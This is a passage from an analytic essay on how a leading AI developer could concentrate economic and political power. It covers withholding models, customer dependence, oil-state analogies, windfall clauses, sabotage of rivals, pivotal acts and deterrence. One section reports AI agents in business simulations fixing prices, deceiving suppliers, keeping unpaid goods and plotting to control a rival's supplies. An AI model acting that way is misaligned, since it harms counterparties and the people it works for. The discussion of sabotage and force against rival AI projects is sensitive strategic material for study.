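A developer's chips can run for only so many hours, and it can't spend an hour that it sells to a customer on its own research. Suppose for now that it can't get more chips. Let $b$ be what a customer pays for an hour of its best model, and $o$ what a customer pays for an hour of an older one. Selling the best model also has a hidden cost, $c$, because competitors can use it in their research and learn from its answers. An hour of sales is then worth

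$$p=\max(b-c,\;o)$$

The developer keeps its best model to itself if helping competitors would cost it more ($c$) than customers would pay for the improvement ($b-o$).

Suppose also that each doubling of the computing power spent on research is worth the same amount. If research gets a share $x$ of the hours, one more hour of it is worth $a/x$, where $a$ is the value of the last hour when research gets everything. The developer will move hours into research until the next one is worth no more than a sale, so research gets a share of $a/p$, or all the hours if $a$ is greater than $p$. Here are three invented cases, in dollars per hour:

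| Situation | Best model, $b$ | Help to rivals, $c$ | Older model, $o$ | Research, $a$ | Share of hours kept | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close competitors | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 20% | Its best model |
| A comfortable lead | 12 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 50% | An older model |
| AI does most of the research | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 100% | Nothing |

When competitors are close, a developer has good reason to sell its best model. An older one would earn little because customers can get a better model elsewhere, and competitors learn little from a model that resembles their own. A developer with a comfortable lead can make good money from an older model that still beats everyone else's, so it has less reason to reveal its best one. Once AI does most of the research, each hour of the AI's work may be too valuable to the developer's own research to sell.

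Developers that need cash will sell more than this. Suppose each dollar of sales lets a company raise another dollar from investors. The company with a comfortable lead would then sell its best model after all and keep only about a fifth of its hours for its own use, though the third company would still sell nothing. A developer that could easily rent more chips would both sell more and keep more for itself, so the trade-off is this sharp only while chips are scarce.

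The developer could also use its AI to run other businesses. If a law firm pays $6 for an hour of AI and charges its clients $50 for the result, the developer might prefer to open its own law firm. It would need licences, clients and someone legally liable for mistakes, and existing law firms could compete by buying similar models from other developers. If no other developer had a similar model, it could enter one industry after another with a tool that its competitors couldn't buy. Its share of the market for AI models would fall towards zero as it stopped selling access, so a regulator watching that share might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

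### Two versions of the same model

Anthropic already sells its best public model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Both are the same underlying model, according to its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in June that Mythos could cause havoc in finance, infrastructure and national security if it fell into the wrong hands (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*).

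This reason is credible, given how good Mythos was at hacking by then. But the arrangement also lets Anthropic decide who gets the full model, and a security company would gain a lot if Anthropic accepted it and refused its main competitor. Korinek and Vipra had a similar concern about GPT-4, because OpenAI gave some companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, access before their competitors. It would be a bad sign if Anthropic's refusals were based on commercial rivalry instead of risk, but outsiders can't check this unless they know which applicants Anthropic turned down, and why. Anthropic has gone too far to protect its position at least once, with a policy that could secretly worsen its AI's answers to people who seemed to be training competing models. It reversed the policy after criticism, according to *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026).

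### AI agents told to make money

If a company's leaders let AI run the business and told it to make as much money as possible, the AI might shut out competitors without the leaders ever deciding to do so. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test of AI agents from Andon Labs, simulates this arrangement on a small scale. A model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location.

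Some AI models have fixed prices in business simulations. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only one of three models in the Arena to propose price-fixing, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could dictate that competitor's prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later game, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

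Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among these newer models in September, though all three deceived their suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Price-fixing wasn't necessary for doing well. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 from a start of $500, compared with $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, one of the models that had coordinated prices in the earlier game.

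The models had a single goal and may have inferred that no real people would suffer, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would do in a real company. A cartel is also poor evidence about dominance, because it needs willing competitors. Fable 5's plan to control a competitor's supplies is much closer to what Standard Oil did, but Andon Labs reports it as a single instance. The results do suggest that a company's leaders would have to tell their AI which methods were off limits and check that it complied.

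### Altman and Meta on control by a few

In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Sam Altman warned against a few companies or people controlling AI. He said that people who fear losing control of AI might help bring about such concentration by giving up too much liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a reference to Amodei, who wants more government regulation. Altman runs OpenAI, which competes with Amodei's company and which such regulation would restrict. OpenAI's most powerful models were still closed at the time, though it had released two open-weight models the year before.

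Meta made a similar case that month in *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, the company argues, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, it says, if only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others. Meta therefore wants to give everyone a personal AI agent, with free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power.

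Meta proposes its own product as the remedy, and says that power will shift towards large institutions if most of the other developers lead instead. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising and partly because it had started late, when its models weren't good enough to sell against the best. A company in that position might stop giving its models away if it took the lead.

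Altman and Meta may still be right about the danger, but Meta's plan would give everyone the use of superintelligence without control over it. If billions of people relied on agents that ran on Meta's computers, Meta could change the terms for all of them at once, which it couldn't do to people who had downloaded an open-weight model. Meta also promises that the auction will direct its computing capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but it doesn't say that its own researchers would have to bid for computing time like everyone else.

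## Using AI to extract wealth from others

A company that dominates a market can charge high prices, but its customers may still be glad that it exists. Economists call some of its income rent, which is income beyond what is needed to keep a resource in use, earned because others have no alternative. A singer who would perform for $50,000 a year but earns $5 million collects $4.95 million in rent, and the audience still enjoys the concerts. Extracting wealth is worse than collecting rent, because it means using people's lack of alternatives to leave them worse off than if the company didn't exist.

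### A cure, a tax office and a mine

Suppose a company's AI finds the only cure for a fatal disease. The company makes each treatment for $1,000 and sells it for $200,000. Much of the price is rent, although some of it pays for research that failed. Patients who buy the cure survive, and those who can't afford it are no worse off than before, so the company isn't extracting anything, even if the price is cruel. But suppose several rivals would have found other cures a few months later, and the company used its lead to patent all of them first. Patients would then get a cure a few months early but pay a monopoly price for up to 20 years, instead of choosing between competing drugs.

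A government's tax office might also become unable to function without one company's AI. The company could use this dependence without ever raising its price. Its chief executive might mention to a minister that a pending competition case is a distraction, and both would know that the tax system depends on the company. This becomes extraction once the government has to give up more than it ever gained from the AI, even though every contract was voluntary and the AI may have saved the government money for years.

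A third company's AI works out which minerals robot factories will need, and the company buys the deposits before anyone else sees their value. The sellers could have refused, so the company hasn't extracted wealth from them, though they will regret the sale. Laws against insider trading mostly cover financial assets, not land. Later buyers lose because they must buy from one owner instead of choosing among many competing ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts similar races for resources in space, and recommends working on a legal framework for property claims there before the races start.

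### How dependence raises the price

Suppose the tax office spends $1 billion a year on staff, and an AI company offers to do the same work for $100 million a year. The government accepts and dismisses the staff, who find other jobs. Over the next few years, the company's competitors fall behind and close. Hiring and training a new workforce would now cost $3 billion, on top of salaries. Going back to the old system would therefore cost $13 billion over ten years, so the company can charge up to $1.3 billion a year, even if it had no plan to do so when it made its first offer. That price is 13 times the original and 30% more than the office spent on staff before it used AI.

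The company could also ask for better terms, such as access to tax records or immunity from lawsuits, or for a change in policy, which might be worth more to it than money. Voters may notice that the company's bill has grown thirteenfold, but few will notice a small amendment to competition law. If that amendment keeps new suppliers out, the company's next request will be easier to make.

A simple model shows how much difference dependence makes. Suppose 100 firms could use an AI model, and the most they would pay for a year of it ranges evenly from nothing to $100 million. At a price of $p$ million, $100-p$ firms buy. If it costs $20 million a year to serve each firm, competition pushes the price down to about $20 million and 80 firms buy. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price earns, in millions of dollars,

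$$(p-20)(100-p)$$

which is highest when $p$ is 60. Now suppose that the 80 firms bought the model while it was cheap and dismissed the people who used to do the work. Losing the model would leave each of them $40 million a year worse off than if it had never used AI, so each will pay up to $40 million more to keep it. The monopolist's best single price rises to $80 million.

| Situation | Price, $ million | Firms that buy | Supplier's yearly profit | Customers' yearly gain, compared with never having used AI |
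|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 20 | 80 | 0 | $3.2 billion |
| Monopoly | 60 | 40 | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Monopoly with a separate price for each firm | 20 to 100 | 80 | $3.2 billion | 0 |
| Monopoly after firms become dependent | 80 | 60 | $3.6 billion | –$1.4 billion |
| The same, with a separate price for each firm | 60 to 140 | 80 | $6.4 billion | –$3.2 billion |

An ordinary monopolist takes a large share of the benefit from its sales, but its customers still gain. They lose overall only after they become dependent on it. A company usually can't charge each customer the most they would pay because it doesn't know that amount, but an AI company that handled its customers' accounts and emails might know it quite well.

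Sensible customers would anticipate this and could insist on a long fixed-price contract, keep some of their staff, or divide the work between two suppliers. But a contract can fix a price more easily than it can guarantee the quality of advice or stop the developer from privately lobbying a minister. Nor can one careful customer keep a failing competitor in business. The best protection is to have several developers with similar models. Firms would then depend on AI but not on any particular supplier, as was mostly the case in 2026.

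### How much innovators usually keep

Inventors have rarely kept much of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), the economist William Nordhaus examined American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001 and concluded that innovators captured only a minuscule fraction of what their innovations were worth to society. An earlier version of the study put the share at about 2.2%. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mainly through lower prices. If AI follows this pattern, its developers will make the world much richer but keep very little of the gain.

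The 2.2% has two parts. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the value at first, and that this share then shrinks by about 20% a year as others imitate them. If $a$ is the initial share, $\delta$ is the rate at which it shrinks and $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount future benefits, an innovator keeps

$$\frac{a\,\rho}{\rho+\delta}$$

of the total. With a discount rate of 9%, this comes to 2.2%. Both $a$ and $\delta$ depend on competition. If nobody could ever imitate the innovator, $\delta$ would be zero and the share would be 7%. The monopolist in the table that charges everyone $60 million keeps two thirds of the gain, since it makes $1.6 billion and its customers gain $0.8 billion. If imitation eroded that position at the usual rate, the monopolist would keep 21% of the total, and if nothing eroded it, 67%.

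So Nordhaus's estimate is good evidence about an AI developer with close competitors, but little evidence about one with none. If AI added $50 trillion a year to world output, about half of current output, even 2.2% of that would be $1.1 trillion a year.

### A state that doesn't need its people's taxes

A leading developer would pay some of its income to governments in tax, which could change how those governments treat their citizens. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in countries that depend on oil revenue. They call a country a rentier state if its government gets much of its income from selling a resource, often to foreigners, instead of taxing its people. Such wealth can harm a country's economy or politics, a problem known as the resource curse.

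In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could do the same to countries that are now rich and democratic. Suppose a government spends $195,000 on a child's schooling, and the child grows up to pay $600,000 in tax. The schooling is a good investment even for a ruler who cares only about revenue. If AI cuts the adult's wages, and therefore the tax, by 80%, the government gets back only $120,000. They expect governments to neglect schools, roads and courts once these no longer pay for themselves, and companies to stop competing for employees. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provided about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

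But governments also support people from whom they expect no economic return. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again, because pensioners vote. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Dictatorships can treat their people very differently even when they have similar resource income, as Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had, at slightly above $8,000 per person a year. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. A ruler with automated surveillance and armed drones would have less reason to fear revolt,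 and so less reason to fund welfare.

One reader of the forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that countries like Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much. The reader also thought it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving, with a few owners still in control. The first objection is fair, so it makes sense to look at studies of many countries.

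### What oil did to governments

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews hundreds of studies of the political resource curse and finds strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive and increases some kinds of corruption. Between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic. The most common explanation is that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy off opponents, so fewer people demand a say in government. An experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia supports part of this explanation. Villagers monitored public officials more closely after a treatment about taxation, but not after one about windfall revenue.

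*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) challenged this conclusion, arguing that earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with other lasting differences between countries. It compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980, but that after 1980 those without much oil did so more than twice as often.

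Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the rent. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poor countries. Governments then seized the industry, and the money went to rulers. If they are right, a developer that kept its profits might do less damage to its country's politics than one that paid half of them in tax, though it would have more money to gain power itself. A government also couldn't remove the danger simply by taxing or nationalising the company.

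In a later paper, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) tracked 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. Many countries without oil also became more democratic in those decades, so it is more informative to compare the 36 with the trend among oil producers. Relative to that trend, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points on a 100-point scale after 15 years. AI revenue has no obvious equivalent to the depletion of an oil field.

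Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the political curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Some of these are tiny states that might have become part of larger neighbours without oil, so they may be in the data only because oil helped them survive. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner find no general curse, and they point out that Latin America's oil producers became democracies. Swenson and Schmoll write in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana, which began pumping oil in 2019, hasn't followed the expected path either, though it has had only a few years to do so. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson write that researchers still don't agree that the curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that a lot of oil stabilises authoritarian rule.

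Oil seems to have helped dictators stay in power, at least since the 1970s, but there is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. That is somewhat reassuring about AI in the United States or Europe. However, oil money never replaced a country's teachers, officials and soldiers, as AI might, so even the Saudi government still needs many people to cooperate.

### Getting poorer without anyone taking the money

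Drago and Laine describe powerful people and organisations following their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues think the same outcome could come about without anybody seeking power. Wages have been about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Businesses mostly make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have the money. If AI did the work, income would go to the owners of AI instead of workers, and businesses would make whatever those owners, or the AI systems themselves, bought.

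People might become richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse outcome, AI businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If this quadrupled the cost of housing and food, a family whose income had doubled would still be poorer, even though nobody had cheated them and no company had raised its prices out of greed.

The state could tax AI and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Broad ownership of AI companies seems better, since shareholders would have a legal claim to profits and wouldn't have to rely on the state's generosity. However, a state that didn't need its citizens could also take their shares.

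*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress would continue uninterrupted while people gradually lost power. This is a real weakness, because mass unemployment would probably cause strikes, bank failures and a backlash from voters well before anyone had automated the police, and any of these could slow AI progress. The assumption is more plausible if one developer has a decisive lead, because that developer could automate work faster than voters could react. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also matters for premise 3, that organisations with such power tend to seek more. If they are right, a developer whose leaders had no wish to exploit anyone could still end up with most of the world's income.

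### The East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company had both a trading business and an army, and used each to help the other. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600, and for a century and a half it was mainly a merchant in India, paying for Bengal's cloth with silver. In 1757 the company conspired with one of the commanders serving Bengal's ruler, defeated the ruler at Plassey with troops under Robert Clive, and put the commander on the throne. In 1765, after the company won another victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes from more than 20 million people, and it could now use tax revenue from Bengal to buy cloth there.

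The company's agents also extracted wealth from weavers by forcing them to sell only to the agents. The weavers had previously been able to sell to French, Dutch and Asian merchants. William Bolts, a former employee, wrote in 1772 that the agents paid 15% to 40% less than the open market. Bolts had a grudge, since the company had deported him, but other records describe similar coercion. Drought brought famine in 1769 and 1770, and millions of people died. Warren Hastings, who became governor soon afterwards, estimated that the province had lost a third of its inhabitants, and reported that tax collections in 1771 were nevertheless higher than in 1768.

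Britain was slow to intervene, partly because it shared in the proceeds. From 1767 the company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. The company ran out of money in a financial crisis in 1772, and Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year. In return, Parliament limited its dividends and began to regulate its rule in India. A government board took charge of its political decisions in 1784. Parliament ended most of its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and closed its trading business in 1833. The Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a great rebellion and 101 years after Plassey, but Bengalis still had no vote.

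The East India Company lost its independence because it relied on a stronger state, Britain, for its charter, naval protection and emergency credit. An AI developer with a decisive lead might need none of these. The company also relied on Indian soldiers and bankers, who could in principle have refused to help, whereas a developer could use AI to do much of their work.

The history fits premise 3 less neatly in one respect. The directors in London often told their employees to avoid expensive wars, and the employees ignored them because conquest made them rich. Clive alone received £234,000 after Plassey. Obedient AI wouldn't take bribes, so directors could enforce restraint if they wanted it. They would also have fewer people to persuade if they wanted conquest.

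Other chartered companies behaved differently where people could choose whom to trade with. The Hudson's Bay Company claimed about a third of what is now Canada, but it relied on Indigenous trappers for furs, and they could sell to the French instead. The economic historians Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis found that the company paid more for beaver where French competition was strong. The legal right to rule a territory evidently mattered less than whether the people in it could trade with someone else.

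### A promise to share the profits

A developer could promise in advance to give much of its wealth away. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of any profit that is enormous compared with the world economy. The contract would work like an income tax with brackets. The table applies the paper's illustrative rates to a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in a year when world output is $100 trillion.

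| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates | Donation on a profit of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $800 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 |

The company would donate $809 billion, about 16% of its profit and roughly $100 for each person in the world. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only Saudi Aramco made enough profit to reach even the 1% bracket. They included that bracket to get companies used to paying while the amounts were small, and to make it harder for companies to argue later that they had never meant to be bound. OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns was a related idea.

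A dominant company could keep to the contract and still pay very little. The clause applies to profit, and a company that spends all its income on chips and factories makes none. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the rates so that a company always keeps more if it earns more, which removes one reason to hide profits. But a company trying to outgrow its rivals would reinvest its income anyway, and one that kept its best model for its own research might have little income to share. If the company simply refused to pay, the charities or public bodies owed the money would have to sue, and someone would have to be able to enforce the court's judgment.

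The legal case for the clause also gets weaker as the windfall becomes more likely. American company directors have to act in the company's interest, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that they are allowed to sign because the expected cost is low and the goodwill is valuable. A 1% chance of owing $809 billion has an expected cost of about $8 billion, before discounting for the years until payment. At a 50% chance, the expected cost is about $400 billion, and shareholders have a much better case for stopping the directors.

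Even a company that paid in full would keep 84% of the profit and all of its power. It might also become harder to restrain. O'Keefe and colleagues list as one benefit of signing that people who expect a share of the money if the company succeeds may pressure governments not to interfere with it.

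## Using AI to stop rivals

A developer with high profits and dependent customers can still lose them to a competitor that builds something better. It can respond in four ways, which differ in how much the competitor can still do afterward. Outcompeting means selling a better or cheaper product, so the competitor loses customers but keeps its staff, chips and models. Denial means keeping the competitor from getting the chips, models, data, staff or permission it needs, without attacking it. Sabotage means damaging what the competitor already has, for instance by hacking its computers and corrupting its models. Force means using or threatening violence against the competitor's people or buildings.

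Sabotaging or attacking a competitor is a crime for a company almost everywhere, while outcompeting it is legal and denying it resources usually is too. Governments sometimes do use sabotage against rivals. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel wrote Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed, at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. The line between denial and sabotage can also be unclear. Anthropic's abandoned policy of secretly worsening some of its AI's answers came close to sabotage, because suspected competitors might have kept building with the worsened answers.

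### From competing to attacking

Suppose a developer's leaders believe that a competitor will soon build superintelligence, and that this has a 50% chance of ending in disaster because the competitor is careless or malicious. The table gives invented numbers for each way they could respond. Harsher measures make the competitor less likely to finish but raise the risk of retaliation or war.

| Response | Competitor finishes | Disaster from its AI | Disaster from retaliation | Total risk | Total risk if it can't retaliate |
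|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcompeting | 80% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Denial | 50% | 25% | 1% | 26% | 25% |
| Sabotage | 20% | 10% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Force | 2% | 1% | 30% | 31% | 1% |

Leaders who accept these numbers and care only about avoiding disaster should choose sabotage while the competitor can retaliate, and force once it can't. If they put the chance of disaster at 2% instead of 50%, they should do nothing harsher than compete while the competitor can retaliate, but force still gives the lowest risk once it can't. A decisive lead can therefore make force attractive even to leaders who are only slightly worried. Only considerations that the calculation leaves out would hold them back, such as the law, the people who would get hurt, and the chance that they have misjudged their competitor or themselves.

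The competitor can do the same calculation, so it may attack first, while it still can. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this situation with a nuclear standoff. Let $V$ be what a country would gain by destroying its enemy's weapons, $I$ the cost of attacking, $D$ the damage if the enemy retaliates, and $\pi$ the chance that the attack leaves the enemy nothing to retaliate with. Attacking is worthwhile only if

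$$V > \frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

If $I$ is 1 and $D$ is 100, a strike with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 910. At a 90% chance, victory only has to be worth more than about 12. Nuclear deterrence works because hidden missiles and submarines keep the chance of a successful strike, $\pi$, small, so both sides can safely wait. According to the paper, waiting isn't safe in an AI race, because the winner would dominate the loser completely and leave it unable to retaliate.

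That assumes superintelligence could neutralise the loser's existing nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect these weapons even from superintelligence. But they warn that a country might attack in a crisis merely because it feared losing its weapons. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries might go to war, each expecting to win.

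### How developers practise denial

The mildest form of denial is in the small print. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones.

Developers have also cut off competitors' access to their models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that it gave Windsurf, a coding software company, after reports that OpenAI was going to buy it. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Anthropic restored access after OpenAI's purchase fell through and another company bought Windsurf. In August Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, but offered to keep allowing access for safety tests and comparisons. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard practice and that Anthropic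 could still use OpenAI's. None of this did OpenAI much harm, because it had good models of its own, but a similar decision by a developer with a decisive lead could put a company out of business.

The biggest dispute is about copying rivals' models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese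 lab of distilling models*, 2026).

Anthropic's main argument is that distillation threatens security. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with bioweapons and cyberattacks, and a copy made by distillation is unlikely to refuse as reliably. Foreign developers could also supply the copied abilities to armies and surveillance agencies. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the opposite view. In it, Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" to keep its monopoly.

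American officials have taken Anthropic's side. In September 2026 the National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to extract abilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic showed how much of China's progress came from distillation, so the accusations could be true and still explain little of why Chinese models are good. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. Martindale adds that developers may be able to stop direct extraction fairly easily but will find it harder to stop competitors from buying other people's conversations with their models, which gives developers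 another reason to keep their best models to themselves.

The security argument seems sincere, but it applies to open-weight models as well as foreign copying, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. The contract terms also forbid distillation by an American competitor that would add good safeguards of its own.

Chips are much harder to copy than answers, so withholding them is a more powerful way to hold back rivals. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has lobbied to keep the restrictions tight. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes an essay in which he wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". The chipmaker Nvidia has lobbied against the restrictions, arguing that they cost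 America sales and encourage China to make its own chips. Neither company is neutral, since each one's position matches its financial interest, though that doesn't make either of them wrong.

A determined government might get around the restrictions by spending more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a chip from the Chinese company Huawei was only two to three times worse in performance per dollar than a comparable Nvidia chip. He expected China to compete by building more power stations and stealing American algorithms. Restricting sales could then lead to sabotage, because a country that can't buy what it needs has more reason to steal it, and its rival has more reason to disable whatever it steals.

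### The argument for a pivotal act

A developer might want to stop its rivals for unselfish reasons. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that even a responsible developer would have to do so. He reasoned that chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the first builds only a weak, safe system, a less careful developer will build a dangerous one later. He concluded that the first developer must use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building AI that destroys the world.

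Yudkowsky's usual example of using AI to stop rivals is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI runs on, worldwide. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. No weak AI could do anything on that scale, so the developer would need to control an AI capable of killing everyone.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, had criticised such plans a few weeks earlier in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). Critch agreed that AI could cause extinction and that a careless project would probably follow a safe one if the world allowed it. But he argued that a developer could show its AI's abilities to influential outsiders who used to doubt them, and that those outsiders could help to regulate everyone, so the developer wouldn't have to stop the careless project on its own.

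Critch also thought that intending a pivotal act would do harm long before anyone attempted it. The developer would have to hire people comfortable with hostility to the rest of the world, and other organisations would stop cooperating with it. Employees who left would reveal the plan. Competitors would then fear for their safety and take more risks to win, much as greater enmity makes teams less careful in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Once the developer had a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to act quickly, before anybody could stop them. Critch supported developing ways to shut down runaway AI, such as devices that disable hardware without explosives, but wanted someone other than AI developers to control them.

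One reader replied that people who favour pivotal acts have considered governments but don't expect them to listen, and that "humanity should do X" isn't a plan. In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions share the work through a series of smaller steps. That would require more coordination but involve less extreme risk. The disagreement is largely about whether governments will act on evidence in time. Governments have since shown that they can order a developer to withdraw a model, which supports Critch's view, but they haven't had to stop a developer with a decisive lead.

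Critch wrote in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to endorse pivotal acts. This is mildly reassuring, though none of them could have carried one out at the time. A company would also find it hard to prepare for one in secret. Destroying chips around the world, for example, would require building and delivering a great many machines, as well as a clever AI.

Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument for a country, saying that the United States and its allies should win the race and then use their lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else, offering peaceful uses of AI in return. He considers a treaty before they win "fanciful", because each side would be too tempted to break it. Amadori and colleagues point out that forcibly stopping every other AI programme would make the first developer's dominance permanent, whether it acted for safety or for power. The losers would have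 to trust it to keep its side of any deal.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government that expects a rival to behave like this may try to stop it earlier. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to turn that threat into a stable system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any country that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI could expect others to sabotage its project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks against data centres, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every government knew this, none would have much reason to make such a bid.

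The critics Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list ways in which this differs from nuclear deterrence:

- A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step clearly justifies bombing anyone.
- A country might hide its progress or spread its computers over many sites.
- Its rivals might be unable to tell who had sabotaged them, or might recover quickly.
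- A threat to attack American data centres might be a bluff, because the United States suggested in 2018 that it could answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that their system depends on disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't need a guaranteed counterattack or proof of who was responsible. The data centres that train frontier models are also too big and give off too much heat to hide easily. Hendrycks and Khoja consider fully automated AI research the clearest line to defend. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If it took days, as another critic fears, the system would need an earlier line.

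The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues raise a harder objection. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well keep going, since it might succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such a country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. This is a good reason to think the threat would delay a determined leader. To deter one, the threatened attack would have to do more damage than losing the programme, and an attack on that scale would start to look like war.

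The system would also be weakest when the world most needed it, because a foreign government can threaten a company's data centres only until the company, or the government that protects it, has AI good enough to defend them. The threat works against cautious front-runners as well as aggressive ones, so a country that was behind could use it simply to hold back a competitor.

### Why a race for dominance might defeat itself

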